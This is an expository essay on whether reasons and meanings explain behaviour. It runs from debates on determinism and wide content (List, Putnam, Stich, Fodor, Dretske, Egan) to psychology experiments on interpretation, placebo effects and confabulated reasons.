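Determinism might still threaten explanation by reasons in another way. We usually suppose that the man could have left his hat where it was, and that his reasons explain why he didn't. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) argues that he could have left it there even if physics is deterministic.

If physics is deterministic, two complete physical histories that match up to some moment also match ever after. But psychologists describe people much less finely than physicists do, so many physical states count as the same state of an agent and his surroundings. List writes σ for the function that takes each physical state to the agent-level state it realises. Here are two possible histories of the man in the garden:

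| | Ten past three | Quarter past three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical history A | Exact state a₁ | Exact state a₂ |
| Physical history B | Exact state b₁ | Exact state b₂ |
| Agent-level description | The same in both: he wants his hat and has a ladder | Different: he is on the ladder in A and ringing a neighbour in B |

The physical histories never branch, since a₁ always leads to a₂ and b₁ to b₂. But the agent-level states are the same at first, σ(a₁) = σ(b₁), and then differ, σ(a₂) ≠ σ(b₂). If the two histories also match at the agent level at every earlier time, the same agent-level past leads to a climb in one and a phone call in the other. List calls an action *agentially possible* if it happens in at least one history that shares the agent-level past, so both actions are agentially possible for the man.

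List takes this kind of possibility seriously because our best theories of human choice need it. Decision theorists describe people as choosing from several options, and adding an option can change the theorists' predictions even if nobody takes it. List thinks we should believe in these options for the same reason we believe in electrons. He also argues that people ordinarily mean this kind of possibility when they say "could". "Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar" normally means that he could have done so given his capacities as an agent, not given the whole physical history of the world.

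Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, object that the man was actually in a₁ and that, given that state and the laws of physics, he was never going to ring his neighbour. If we know only the agent-level facts, we cannot tell whether he will ring, but they call this "only an epistemic limitation on our part".

*No Easy Compatibilism* compares the man to someone playing a video game. It seems to the player that either of two things could happen next, but the game's code is in a state that can lead to only one of them. If she found this out, she would be right to conclude that she had no real alternative. The paper argues that List has to let either the past or the laws of nature vary to give the man an alternative, and that he does not explain why we may do that.

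Other critics raise related objections to List. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model on assumptions to which he thinks List is committed, and concludes that agents cannot do otherwise if physical determinism is true. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that List's model is coherent but doubts that it addresses the traditional problem. A kind of choice that is adequate for predicting behaviour may not be enough to make someone deserve blame.

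List replies to the charge of ignorance that he defines agent-level possibility by agent-level states alone, so his critics are only repeating that physics is deterministic. That is a fair point about his definition, but the same method would give a tossed coin two open futures. If we describe the coin only as spinning in the air, some exact ways of spinning lead to heads and others to tails. Most people would say that we had left out the details, not that the coin could really have landed either way.

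Whether determinism is true matters more for blame than for explanation by reasons. When the neighbour says that the man climbed because he wanted his hat, she implies that he would probably have stayed on the ground if he had not wanted it. She does not imply that he might have stayed there if everything, including his want, had been the same. If anything, indeterminism makes his action harder to explain, because a want that leaves it possible for him to climb or stay does not fully explain why he climbed.

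List sees this difficulty and distinguishes what is possible for an agent from what is rational for him or what he endorses. Martin Luther could have renounced his criticism of the Church, but he had reasons not to. The reply is sensible, but Luther's reasons would explain his stand just as well if he could not have done anything else.

### Sapolsky and Mitchell

In 2023 two scientists published opposing books on free will. In *Determined*, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that everything a person does results from earlier causes, including what happened in their brain a second before, their hormones that morning, their childhood, their genes and the culture they grew up in. He finds no point in this history where a free choice could enter, and concludes that nobody deserves blame or praise.

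Sapolsky does not deny that people have intentions. He objects that we judge people by their intentions without asking where those came from. But an action can be explained both by a want and by the history of that want. Suppose the man wants his hat back because his father gave it to him. Then the gift helps to explain the climb by way of his wanting the hat. Even if Sapolsky is right about blame, the neighbour could still be right about why the man climbed.

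Kevin Mitchell, a neurogeneticist, argues in *Free Agents* that physics is not deterministic. He thinks the physical details leave some of the future open, and that an organism's overall organisation, including its goals and beliefs, helps settle what happens. He also claims that patterns of neural activity have effects because of what they mean. Neurons are often insensitive to much of the detail in the signals they receive, so many signals that differ in detail but share an overall pattern have the same effect. Evolution and learning have shaped these responses to suit what the patterns stand for.

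The claim about meaning does not seem to depend on the claim about chance. A deterministic neuron could also be insensitive to detail, just as a lock opens whatever the colour of the key. As the chancy version of the ladder showed, an open future is not enough to give goals a role. Sapolsky argues that even if quantum events did affect behaviour, they would make it random, not free. He seems to be right, but this is no objection to what Mitchell says about meaning.

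A more serious objection is that the receiving neurons may be responding only to the overall pattern, which is a physical property, like an average firing rate. The pattern may stand for a hat on a roof because of what the man has seen and learned, but if a surgeon accidentally produced exactly the same pattern in the same brain, the receiving neurons would presumably respond in the same way.

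## Whether meanings fixed by history and surroundings can affect behaviour

Nerves and muscles act only where they are, so whatever lifts the man's foot onto the ladder seems to be inside his body at the time. But his belief is about his own hat, and not another of the same make, because he bought that one, wore it and saw it blow away. If what he believes depends on his history and surroundings, it is hard to see how that could affect what his legs do.

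O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, sets out the difficulty as three widely accepted claims that cannot all be true. Roughly, they are:

1. Mental states cause behaviour because of what they represent.
2. The internal properties of the brain do not fix what mental states represent.
3. The brain causes behaviour because of its internal properties.

Unlike the exclusion argument, this problem is only about meaning, and it would remain even if every other mental property were a property of the brain.

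### Twin Earth

The best-known argument for claim 2 is a thought experiment in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975). Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, so like Earth that some of its people speak English. The liquid they call "water" tastes like water, quenches thirst and fills the lakes, but it is not H₂O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ.

Putnam imagines a man on Earth in 1750 and his double on Twin Earth, both called Oscar, who have the same thoughts and feelings. The Oscar on Earth uses "water" to talk about H₂O, while his double uses it to talk about XYZ, a liquid that nobody on either planet could then tell apart from H₂O. Putnam argues that the word did not cover both liquids even in 1750, because someone who points at a glass and calls it water means whatever is the same liquid as most of what people around him call water. Scientists may need a long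 time to find out what that liquid is. If the Oscar on Earth had visited Twin Earth and called the liquid there water, he would have been wrong, though chemists would have needed about fifty years to discover the mistake.

Strictly, the two Oscars cannot be exact copies, because human bodies are largely water. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but by "elm" he still meant elms, as other English speakers do. On a Twin Earth where people had swapped the two words, his molecule-for-molecule double would have meant beeches by "elm". Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

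He was writing about words, but other philosophers soon said the same about thoughts. Content that depends on a person's surroundings or history is *wide* (or *broad*), and content that depends only on what is inside the person is *narrow*. The two Oscars' beliefs differ in wide content, yet both men reach for the jug when thirsty, and their arms move in the same way.

### Stich's autonomy principle

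In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978), Stich argued from cases like these that a science of behaviour cannot use most ordinary beliefs. His main premise, the *principle of psychological autonomy*, is that psychologists should explain behaviour only by properties that a person must share with an exact physical replica.

The principle seems right in some cases. Suppose Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. He may know this, or he may merely believe it because he heard it from someone who was guessing. He would write the same answer either way, so the difference between knowing and merely believing does not help explain what he writes.

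Stich adds that two people do not have the same belief if one's belief is true and the other's is false. He describes an ancestor in 1700 who hears that lizards dissolve in water, believes it, and drops one into a bucket of water to dissolve it. The ancestor has a double on Twin Earth, where some lizards do dissolve in XYZ. The ancestor's belief is false and the double's is true, so they have different beliefs, though they are physically identical. By the autonomy principle, believing that lizards dissolve in water therefore cannot explain why the ancestor dropped the lizard into the bucket.

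The same problem arises for beliefs about oneself and one's location. A newly made replica of Stich would wrongly say that he had once tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem. If someone froze Stich, stored him in Iceland for a century and then thawed him, he would still believe that there were strawberry farms nearby. That belief would now be false, even though his brain was the same as before.

The same problem arises for the man's belief that his hat is on the roof. A replica of him might have seen a black bag that, from the window, looks exactly like a hat. Only the man's belief is true, so on Stich's view the two have different beliefs, but they climb their ladders in exactly the same way.

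Stich did not claim to have ruled out every psychological law that mentions beliefs. He also admitted that people don't always sort beliefs as his argument requires. If two candidates each believe they will win the next election, we can say they believe the same thing, though at most one of them is right. Stich gave little support for the autonomy principle in the paper because, as he later explained, he thought it obvious.

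### Fodor and narrow content

Fodor wanted psychology to keep content, so he looked for a kind of content that replicas share. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he proposed that the narrow content of a thought is a function, in the mathematical sense, from contexts to truth conditions. Given Earth as the context, the function for Oscar's thought that water is wet gives the condition that H₂O is wet, and given Twin Earth, it gives the condition that XYZ is wet. The sentence "I am hungry" works similarly, since everyone who says it follows the same rule but makes a different claim.

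Critics doubted that this was a kind of content at all. O'Brien quotes the philosopher Uriah Kriegel's complaint that someone who thinks of an apple is thinking about a fruit, not a function. Stich had raised a similar worry in 1978. He thought that what the replicas in his examples share is hardly a belief, because it does not refer to anything and is neither true nor false.

Fodor also argued that wide content could not figure in causal explanations of behaviour. He accepted that sciences often classify things by their relations to other things, as astronomers do when they call something a planet, but he thought they do so only when the relation affects a thing's causal powers. *Content and Context* (Baker 1994) examines the test he proposed. Thoughts about water lead to drilling for water, and thoughts about XYZ lead to drilling for XYZ. Fodor says this is true only because of how we describe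 the drilling, so it does not show a difference in causal power. By contrast, if thinking about topology gave people headaches, that would be a real causal connection, because we could discover it only by observation.

Baker replies with a story about a quiz show. English speakers use "jade" for two stones, jadeite and nephrite. Another community uses the word only for jadeite. Two physically identical women, one from each community, go on identical quiz shows, and each host holds up a piece of nephrite. Neither woman knows that there are two stones, and each says, "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins the grand prize and retires, while her double loses and goes back to work. Their beliefs differ only in wide content, and it isn't true by definition that having a belief with certain truth conditions leads to winning a quiz show.

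This seems to refute Fodor's test as he stated it. But the host would also have had to accept the answer from a contestant who had memorised the sentence without understanding it. What people in the community mean by "jade" affects both what the woman believes and whether she wins, so the wide content of her belief need not have caused her to win.

Fodor gave up narrow content in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) because he had come to think that psychology could do without it. He had introduced it for cases where people are alike inside but think about different things, and he now thought these cases too unusual to matter. There is no XYZ, so nobody has a double who thinks about it. If inner form and wide content nearly always go together, psychologists can state their laws in terms of wide content, even though the brain carries them out by responding to form.

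This makes the laws usable, but it does not answer the original worry that wide content might reliably accompany the real causes of behaviour without being one of them, like the bricks' origin in Hoboken.

### Burge on the practice of psychology

The American philosopher Tyler Burge rejected the autonomy principle. In a 1979 paper, he describes a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The man is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. But if he had grown up with the same physical makeup among people who used "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, he would have had a different belief, which might have been true.

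In 1986 Burge argued that scientific psychology already classifies mental states by the surroundings of the person who has them. His main example was a theory by the British neuroscientist David Marr of how people recover the shapes and distances of objects from images on the retina. Suppose that a state of someone's visual system usually results from thin shadows, but occasionally from a crack of the same width. Burge thinks the state represents a shadow, so when a crack causes it, the person mistakes the crack for a shadow. If he had lived where there were no such shadows and cracks regularly caused the same state, it would have represented cracks.

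Burge also denied that scientists must classify causes by their local properties just because causes act locally. Biologists, for example, call an organ a heart because of its role in the body around it, even though it pushes blood only by squeezing.

He is right that psychologists talk this way, and the example of the heart shows that there is nothing unscientific about it. But a heart would squeeze in the same way whatever its role, at least for a while. Similarly, the state of the visual system would have the same immediate effects whether it represented shadows or cracks.

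### Dretske on learning and wiring

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought he could show what wide content adds. According to a passage quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, he was prepared to reject outright any theory of meaning that did not make a thing's meaning causally relevant.

Fred Dretske's account appears in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), which illustrates the problem with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the sounds would have shattered the glass without it. Dretske wanted to find cases where the meaning does help cause the effect.

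Dretske begins with a simple kind of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a patient, Colleen, whose spots mean that she has measles. The spots can mean this only if she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same even if she is well. Dretske says that the spots *indicate* measles. Beliefs are more like the sentence, since they can be false, and he tries to explain how a brain state that only indicates something can come to represent it.

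Dretske also distinguishes a *triggering cause*, which sets off a process, from a *structuring cause*, which explains why that trigger has the effect it does. His 2004 paper *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor to move. The hardware and programming are structuring causes because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of doing something else.

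According to Dretske, behaviour is a process in which something inside an agent causes a movement. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates this with the difference between an arm's rising and someone's raising it. If Dretske is right, a physiologist can identify the triggering cause of the arm's rising, while the person's reasons explain why a certain inner state makes the arm rise.

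One of Dretske's examples is a rat that has learned to press a bar for food. Suppose that the bar delivers food only while a lamp is on. On his account, the rat learns as follows:

1. Before training, certain cells in the rat's brain fire when the lamp is on, and only then. Call this firing C. It indicates that the lamp is on, but it does not make the rat press the bar.
2. The hungry rat sometimes presses the bar by accident. Call this movement M. Food follows M only when the lamp is on, and therefore only when C is occurring.
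3. The food strengthens the connection between C and M, until C makes the hungry rat press the bar.
4. C has now acquired the function of indicating that the lamp is on, because it gained control of M by indicating this. It therefore represents the lamp as being on, and can do so falsely. If an experimenter makes the cells fire in the dark, the rat will press the bar and get nothing.

Dretske says that learning has *recruited* C to cause M. When the lamp comes on today, it triggers a press. But C would not have gained control of M if it had indicated something unconnected with the food, such as a passing lorry. So what C indicated helps to explain why it has its effect, unlike the meaning of the soprano's words.

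This seems to remove the conflict between O'Brien's claims. The internal properties of the rat's brain explain how the lamp makes the rat press the bar, and what C indicated explains why the brain has those properties.

### Objections to Dretske

Once the rat has its wiring, its past seems to make no difference to what it does. A second rat that got exactly the same wiring through a freak accident would press the bar just as promptly, although on Dretske's account its brain state would not represent anything. Similarly, Ludwig points out that if we met someone who had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what he did by his reasons. A follower of Dretske could reply that someone without a past has no beliefs. Even if that is true, the neighbour who says "he wanted his hat" does not seem to be talking about how the man's brain developed.

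Ludwig's more technical objection is that content comes too late to explain what Dretske needs it to explain. C represents the lamp only once it has gained control of M, so its representing the lamp cannot explain how it gained control. C gained control because it had *indicated* that the lamp was on. Dretske replied that when we mention the content, we point to that earlier fact. Ludwig asks why we don't simply mention the earlier fact. Dretske's reply seems better than Ludwig allows, because people often explain a thing's present state with a word that refers to its history, as when they call red skin sunburn.

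Another difficulty is that beliefs do not have fixed effects. If you believe that someone has insulted you, you might return the insult, hit him, plot his downfall or do nothing, depending on what else you think and want. Dretske's account explains why C causes the movement it learned to cause, but not why the same belief can lead to something new. The man in the garden may never have had a hat land on a roof before. If so, training cannot have connected his belief that it is there with a movement of his legs. Dretske could say that learning recruits inner states to work together in more flexible ways, but Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this.

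Ludwig adds that a physiologist could also give the structuring causes, perhaps by describing how food changed the connections between the rat's brain cells. That is true, but no description of the rat's brain alone could explain why food kept arriving when C and M occurred together. That explanation has to mention the lamp and the food dispenser, which don't compete with the brain chemistry because both are part of the same history. So Dretske seems to have found a way for an inner state's relation to the outside world to affect behaviour, though it does so through past learning.

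### Program explanation

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit tried to give content a role in explaining what people do now. In one of their examples, someone heats water in a sealed glass flask until it boils and the flask cracks. One molecule hits the glass and breaks a bond, but the temperature also explains the crack. If that molecule had missed, another would almost certainly have done the same. Jackson and Pettit say the temperature *programs* for the crack, because it ensures that some molecule will produce one.

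They thought mental states, including those with wide content, can explain behaviour in a similar way. If Oscar wants a drink and believes there is water in the jug, he is probably in some brain state that will make his arm reach for the jug. We can explain why he reached without knowing which brain state he was in.

Jackson and Pettit call the temperature causally relevant to the crack in the glass, but say that only the molecules produce the crack. A *program explanation* therefore avoids some difficulties about how content could make a muscle move, and like the neighbour's explanation, it shows what would have happened if the details had been different.

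Jackson and Pettit's account is less successful with the part of content that lies outside the body. A belief about XYZ would ensure the same movement as a belief about H₂O, so what ensures the movement seems to be something Oscar and his double share. Jackson and Pettit could answer that we want to explain why Oscar reached for *water*, which his double did not do. But Fodor said that this kind of difference comes only from how we describe behaviour.

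### Explaining success and failure

The man with the ladder comes down with his hat, and his replica comes down with a black bag. Nothing inside them explains this difference, because their bodies were identical until they reached the roof. The man succeeded and the replica failed because only the man's belief was true.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have each developed accounts on which content helps explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. All three connect content with biological *function*, meaning what something is for and not just what it does. A diseased heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it, because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive. Similarly, an inner state can have the function of matching something in the world even when it doesn't match it.

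Millikan focuses on whatever uses a representation. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even when a nervous beaver slaps at nothing.

Neander pays more attention to what an animal's senses have the function of responding to. Toads snap at small things that move like worms, including strips of card that experimenters pull past them. On Millikan's view, the toad's inner state represents food, so a toad that snaps at card has made a mistake. Neander thinks it represents something small that moves like a worm. If so, the toad is right about the card and is only unlucky that it isn't food.

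Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that correct representations explain how a system succeeds at its tasks and incorrect ones explain how it fails. The tasks are outcomes that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has helped to stabilise. An inner state can help the system succeed by correlating with something outside, as the rat's C does with the lamp. A set of states can also help by mirroring how things outside are arranged, as a map does.

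O'Brien uses one of Dretske's own examples to argue that mirroring is what matters. Many thermostats contain a two-metal strip that bends as the temperature changes and switches on the furnace when the room gets cold. Dretske said that the manufacturer chose the strip because it indicates the temperature. O'Brien points out that a strip that heated up but kept its shape would be useless, whereas the thermostat would still work if the strip's shape matched the temperature without being caused by it. He concludes that the strip's changing curve represents the temperature by resembling the pattern of temperature changes.

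This improves on Dretske's description of the thermostat, but it does not show that the resemblance between the strip's curve and the temperature closes the switch. If someone bends the strip with a finger, the furnace comes on even in a warm room. The resemblance instead explains why the thermostat usually succeeds in keeping the house comfortable.

A sceptic can explain a single success without mentioning content. The man's brain sent him up the ladder and his hat was there, so he got it. But people also find their umbrellas, catch their trains and find their parked cars, and they are more likely to do so when they are right about where these things are. The movements and brain states involved have little in common. Describing each case separately leaves out the fact that true beliefs generally help people get what they want.

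Even so, explaining success may not require psychologists to classify inner states by their surroundings. In *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, Buller argues against Millikan that evolutionary explanations of behaviour can mention the environment even if only differences inside the organism matter to psychology. Similarly, a biologist can say that long beaks spread because the flowers were deep, and still decide which beaks are long by measuring them.

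### Egan on content as a gloss

The American philosopher Frances Egan also thinks that scientists need to refer to the environment to explain success, but she denies that meaning has any causal role. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) argues that computational theories of the mind identify inner states without using their content. For example, Marr's theory describes a mechanism that computes a mathematical function from the images in the two eyes. In our environment, its output varies with the distance of surfaces, so we can say that it represents depth.

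If a mutation produced the same mechanism in a place where light travels along bent paths, the mechanism would compute the same function and give the same output, but the output would no longer represent depth. Egan concludes that the mechanism's content is not essential to it as a computational mechanism. Burge is right that Marr describes the states in his theory as representing things in the world, but Egan thinks this description is an addition to the theory of how the mechanism works.

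The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a theory without content could not explain how we see. We want to know how people detect depth, and a theory about mathematical functions seems to answer a different question. Egan replies that this is why we need to add content. Someone who knew only the mathematics could predict the mechanism's output anywhere, but would not know that it enabled an animal to see. In later work she calls the added content a *gloss*, which connects the computation with our original questions.

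On her view, content is wide because our questions are about the world. It can differ between replicas without causing a problem, because it doesn't have to explain their movements. She therefore rejects the first of O'Brien's three claims. In *Reply to Egan*, Stich recalls that his own earlier account also made content depend partly on the person describing it, because how similar people's views are to ours affects what we say they believe.

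Egan gives a convincing account of how one mechanism can have different contents in different places. But calling content a gloss may make it sound more optional than it is. The match between the mechanism's output and the distance of surfaces does not depend on anyone's interests, and without it an animal would soon fall. Egan accepts that the match is real. She and Shea disagree mainly about whether to count it as part of what makes the inner state what it is.

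Whether such meanings can affect behaviour may depend on what cognitive science turns out to be like. In *The causal efficacy of content* (1991), Gabriel Segal and Elliott Sober argued that we should judge whether a property has effects by its role in a science that studies it. They concluded that on some views of cognitive science content has effects, and that on others the question stays open. Segal later wrote a paper called *The Causal Inefficacy of Content*.

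## Experiments that change how people interpret an event and hold the event fixed

Most of the examples so far have been imaginary, but psychologists have run experiments that bear on the same question. They give everyone the same film, story or drug and vary what people take it to be. If people then respond differently, the film, story or drug alone cannot explain the difference.

People who already interpret an event differently may also differ in other ways, so comparing them is not enough to show that interpretation affects what they do. In 1954 Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril reported that Dartmouth and Princeton fans who had watched the same football game each thought the other team had played unfairly. But the fans had chosen their universities, and the two groups may have differed in, for example, which players they watched. In the experiments below, the researchers decided who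 would get which interpretation.

### A distressing film

In the early 1960s the psychologist Richard Lazarus and his colleagues at Berkeley showed people a silent 17-minute film of a rite of passage among the Arunta of Australia, in which men cut the genitals of adolescent boys with a piece of flint. They recorded the viewers' heart rate and *skin conductance*, which is how easily a weak current passes through the skin. Skin conductance rises when people sweat, so it gives a rough measure of stress. Both measures were higher during this film than during one called *Corn Farming in Iowa*.

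Speisman, Lazarus and colleagues (1964) then added soundtracks to the film. One narrator emphasized the pain, the dirt and the danger. Another denied that the boys were harmed and said that they looked forward to joining the men. A third described the operation as a detached anthropologist might, without mentioning feelings. Other viewers watched the film without a soundtrack. Dixon (2021), in *Key Study*, adds that the narrator of the frightening soundtrack spoke in the same flat tone as the others, so the tone of voice could not have been what alarmed viewers.

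Accounts of the results differ. According to Dixon, skin conductance was much higher with the frightening soundtrack, but similar in the other three conditions. Lazarus (1993), in *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions*, recalls that across his film experiments, denial and detachment "markedly lowered" stress compared with no guidance. The 1964 results partly explain the disagreement. Averaged over the whole film, skin conductance differed reliably only between the frightening soundtrack and the two reassuring ones. A comparison at successive points in the film also found a difference between the reassuring soundtracks and silence. There is therefore good evidence that the narration affected stress, but weaker evidence that reassurance reduced it more than silence did.

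A soundtrack also changes what people hear during the film, so the viewers did not all experience quite the same event. In another 1964 experiment, Lazarus and Alfert avoided this problem by playing the denial narration before the film. This reduced stress even more than playing it during the film. Viewers who tended to deny threats also reported being less upset than other viewers but showed more bodily signs of stress.

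Lazarus also used a safety film for woodworkers, in which a circular saw throws a board that kills a man. One of his recorded passages described the accidents to viewers as staged. A viewer who believes this sees the same film but has much less reason to be upset.

*The self control of emotional reactions to stressful film* (1972) points out that such experiments are a limited model of how people control their emotions in real life, partly because most of them study ways of reducing distress. People outside a laboratory also come up with their own interpretations. But having the experimenter supply the interpretations makes it easier to tell whether they have effects. If people came up with their own, a calm temperament might explain both why someone thought of a reassuring interpretation and why she stayed calm.

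### One story heard in two ways

Yeshurun, Swanson and Simony (2017), in *Same Story, Different Story*, used a J. D. Salinger short story in which Arthur comes home from a party without his wife, Joanie, and phones his friend Lee, who has a woman in bed beside him. The story leaves it unclear whether the woman is Joanie.

The researchers gave 20 people a short introduction saying that Lee and Joanie had been having an affair for over a year. They told another 20 that Arthur was paranoid, that the woman was Lee's girlfriend Rose, and that Lee and Rose were desperate to go to sleep. Everyone then listened to the same recording, about eleven and a half minutes long, while lying in a brain scanner.

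Both groups followed the story equally well, answering about 94 per cent of the factual questions correctly. They differed on questions such as why Lee did not want Arthur to come round. The first group tended to say that Arthur would find his wife there, and the second that Lee wanted to sleep. On such questions, the first group's answers fitted the affair 81 per cent of the time, and the second group's answers fitted Arthur's paranoia 74 per cent of the time.

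The scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called *voxels*. For each voxel, the researchers averaged each group's response at 450 moments and calculated the distance between the two averages:

D = √( Σₜ [c(t) − p(t)]² )

Here c(t) is the average response at moment t among people who had read about the affair, and p(t) is the average among those who had read that Arthur was paranoid. To see how large D would be by chance, the researchers shuffled people between the groups 100,000 times and recalculated D each time.

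In 2,009 voxels, the groups' responses differed by more than chance would explain. Many of these voxels were in regions that are active when people think about others' thoughts. The researchers found no systematic difference in the primary auditory cortex, which handles an early stage of sound processing, as one would expect if the sounds were the same and only their interpretation differed. In 72 per cent of the 2,009 voxels, the researchers could use a single listener's response to predict which introduction that listener had read, with an accuracy of 66 to 88 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

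Yeshurun and colleagues also asked five raters how differently they expected the two groups to interpret each of 179 short passages. In 785 voxels, the groups' responses tended to differ more during passages where the raters expected listeners to disagree about what the characters believed. But the average correlation was only 0.23, and no voxel showed such a correlation for the characters' intentions. The raters were also predicting how people would interpret each passage, because asking listeners every four seconds would have disrupted the story.

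Two groups of people always differ in other ways, even if only by chance. Sava-Segal, Grall and Finn (2026), in *Narrative "twist" shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features*, avoided this by having the same people listen to a story twice. A twist in the middle changed how listeners understood the story, so they heard the opening differently the second time, and their brain responses shifted too. The difficulty is that hearing a story a second time changes people's responses even without a twist.

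### Drugs given openly and in secret

Patients who get a painkiller usually know that they are getting it. *Overt versus covert treatment for pain, anxiety, and Parkinson's disease* (2004), by the neuroscientists Luana Colloca, Fabrizio Benedetti and colleagues, reviews experiments that remove this knowledge. In open treatment, a clinician gives the drug at the bedside and says what it is for. In hidden treatment, a programmed pump delivers the same dose through a drip without the patient knowing when. Hidden treatment was less effective for all three conditions. In one experiment, the tranquilliser diazepam reduced anxiety in patients recovering from surgery when they knew they were getting it, but had no detectable effect when they did not.

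These experiments hold the event fixed in the strict sense that the same chemical enters the blood, but they control less well for what else happens at the bedside. A clinician brings company and attention as well as information, and an anxious patient might feel better after a visit that had nothing to do with the drug. To isolate the effect of the patient's belief, an experimenter would have to arrange equally friendly visits for everyone and mention the drug in only half of them.

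Benedetti's group also found part of the physical mechanism. When they tested the painkiller ketorolac on volunteers, open injections worked better than hidden ones, but not when the researchers added naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's own opioids. Expecting relief apparently releases these opioids. A physiologist can describe the opioids' effects without mentioning expectations, but needs the expectation, or the brain state that carries it, to explain why the opioids were released in one group and not the other.

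### Training people to expect the worst

People prone to anxiety tend to resolve ambiguities negatively (MacLeod and Clarke 2013, *Cognitive Bias Modification*). These negative interpretations might cause the anxiety or result from it. Mathews and Mackintosh (2000) tried to find out which by changing people's interpretations in five experiments, reported in *Induced emotional interpretation bias and anxiety*.

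Participants read many short descriptions of social situations that stayed ambiguous until the last word. One might leave open whether the guests at a wedding were laughing with the speaker or at him. One group kept getting pleasant endings and another threatening ones. Both groups then read the same new descriptions, which stayed ambiguous to the end, and each group interpreted them in line with its training.

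The training also affected how anxious people felt, but only if they had to work out the threatening or benign meanings for themselves. This is some evidence against the simpler explanation that people became anxious just because they had seen many unpleasant words.

Therapists have since used such training to treat anxiety, with modest results. In *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2020, Fodor and colleagues combined 65 trials of retraining people's attention or interpretations to reduce anxiety. Training in benign interpretations reduced anxiety by about 0.3 of a standard deviation more than sham training, in which people did similar exercises that favoured neither benign nor threatening interpretations. But results varied so much between trials that a new trial could easily find no benefit. Interpretations may be only a small part of what keeps people anxious, or the exercises may do little to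 change how people interpret events after they go home.

### When people give the wrong reasons

The researchers in these experiments knew what they had varied, but participants often could not have said what had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that this is normal. They thought that we explain our own behaviour using a theory about what would plausibly cause such behaviour, rather than by finding the cause through introspection, and that an onlooker could often use the same theory.

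In their best-known demonstration, 52 people in a shop said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look that suggested they found the question strange.

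People can also get the direction of causation wrong. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating, although they were the same in both. The second group said that these features had made them like him less, but their dislike of him had made the features irritating.

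In 2005, the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with colleagues, reported an effect they called *choice blindness*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give back the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 13 per cent of these swaps at the time. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected. One man praised a woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

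Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their examples do not show how often ordinary explanations are mistaken. They also admitted that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of one of Nisbett's related studies found clear evidence that people did have some access to these processes.

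*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, not what caused the decision, so sceptics have looked for the wrong thing. A shopper might report correctly that she compared the stockings, thought the last pair felt smoother and chose it. The pair's position may have made it feel smoother, but that influence shows up only when someone counts many shoppers' choices. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it does less to support the shopper's explanation, since she would still say that she chose those stockings because they were better.

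Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. The original result therefore seems to be real, but it depends partly on how much attention people pay to their own choices. It may also depend on how much they care about the choice, and few people care much which of two strangers they find more attractive.

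All this is a good reason not to rely on people's explanations of why they acted. It counts much less against the claim that meaning affects behaviour, because some influences that people overlook seem to work through meaning. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named a detergent. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such word pairs, the training raised the average share of target answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. They had missed a cause that depended on what "ocean" and "moon" mean, or at least on which other words people associate with them.

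Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1969 experiment by Zimbardo and colleagues, in which people agreed to take a second series of painful electric shocks. Some had been told that the research was very important, and others that the experimenter was more or less just curious. Those given the poorer reason had weaker skin responses to the shocks and learned faster during them, as if they had decided that the shocks could not be so bad, but they did not report significantly less pain.

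In a 1967 experiment by Valins and Ray, people who were afraid of snakes heard a rhythmic sound while they looked at slides. The sound sped up for slides that warned of an electric shock, but not for pictures of snakes. People who believed they were hearing their own heartbeats later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds had nothing to do with their bodies, but they did not say they were any less frightened of snakes. Several researchers failed to repeat this result in the 1970s, so it is weak evidence. If the result is right, what people believed about the sounds affected how they behaved without affecting how afraid they said they were.

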